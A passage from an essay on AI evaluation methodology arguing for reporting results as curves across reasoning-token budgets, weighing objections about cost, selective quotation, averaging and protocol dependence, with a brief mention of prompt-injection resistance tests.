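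In this example A and B switch ranks on resistance, though there is little evidence that real models do so. The rule matters even without such a reversal, as long as one model's safety score crosses the floor as the budget changes, and there is better evidence for that. In the injection tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, QwQ-32B would miss a floor of 65 with 100 tokens of reasoning and meet it with 16,000.

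### Objections to reporting curves

The most practical objection is cost. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises testers to balance thoroughness against expense. The guidance considers it an open research question whether versions of tests that use less computation are good practice.

Measuring the additional points on a curve takes less compute than it might seem, though. Under an unannounced cap, evaluators can read the results for smaller budgets from the longest runs, with almost no extra compute. Even separate runs at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens use at most 31,000 tokens per task, less than twice the maximum for the largest run alone. Models also often use less than their full allowance. In *APEX-Accounting*, they used 64.7% of the $50 budget on average. The main expense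 is the largest budget, which a test for dangerous capabilities needs anyway. A small evaluator that can't afford it can still publish a curve over smaller budgets and report that it was still rising at the largest budget it tested.

Results at a single budget are largely enough for a company with a fixed limit and its own test set, and NAAIMES likewise advises testing under conditions close to actual use. But a publisher doesn't know its readers' budgets, and a deployer's budget can change when prices fall or a processor gets busier. Results at budgets above and below the current one show how much such a change would matter. In the invented example, a company that raised its limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens without looking at the curve would keep B and give up 16 points of capability.

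Curves also make selective quotation easier, since a company can advertise whichever budget puts its model first. With enough budgets, a model may come first at one of them by chance. If two equally good models were compared at seven budgets, using independent tests at the 5% significance level, the probability of finding at least one false difference would be about 30%. Results from one set of runs are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Publishing a single number doesn't prevent selective quotation, because the company can still choose the budget privately. If the company fixes the budgets before testing and releases the results for every task, readers can see which budget it chose to advertise and how the models compared at the others.

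An average over the budgets is useful only if its weights match how often the reader will use each budget. In the example, A's average capability is 68.3 and B's is 70.3, so a reader who chose by the average would pick B even with a budget of 16,000 tokens.

The strongest objection is that the curve depends on the protocol as much as a single score does. Sun and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone reversed the order of two models at the same token limit. McFadyen and colleagues accept that results depend on the protocol, and ask evaluators to report it and keep it the same when comparing models. They also acknowledge that a shared protocol may understate what some models can do.

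NAAIMES offers a partial solution by separating how models produce answers from how testers grade them. It recommends always grading the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. An evaluator could therefore publish two curves for each model, one under common settings and one with the best settings found for that model, both graded the same way. If two models change places at a similar budget in both comparisons, a buyer can be fairly confident that the prompt didn't cause the reversal. NAAIMES mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, so for safety curves evaluators would also have to decide whether to give every model the same attacks or let the attacker adapt to each one.
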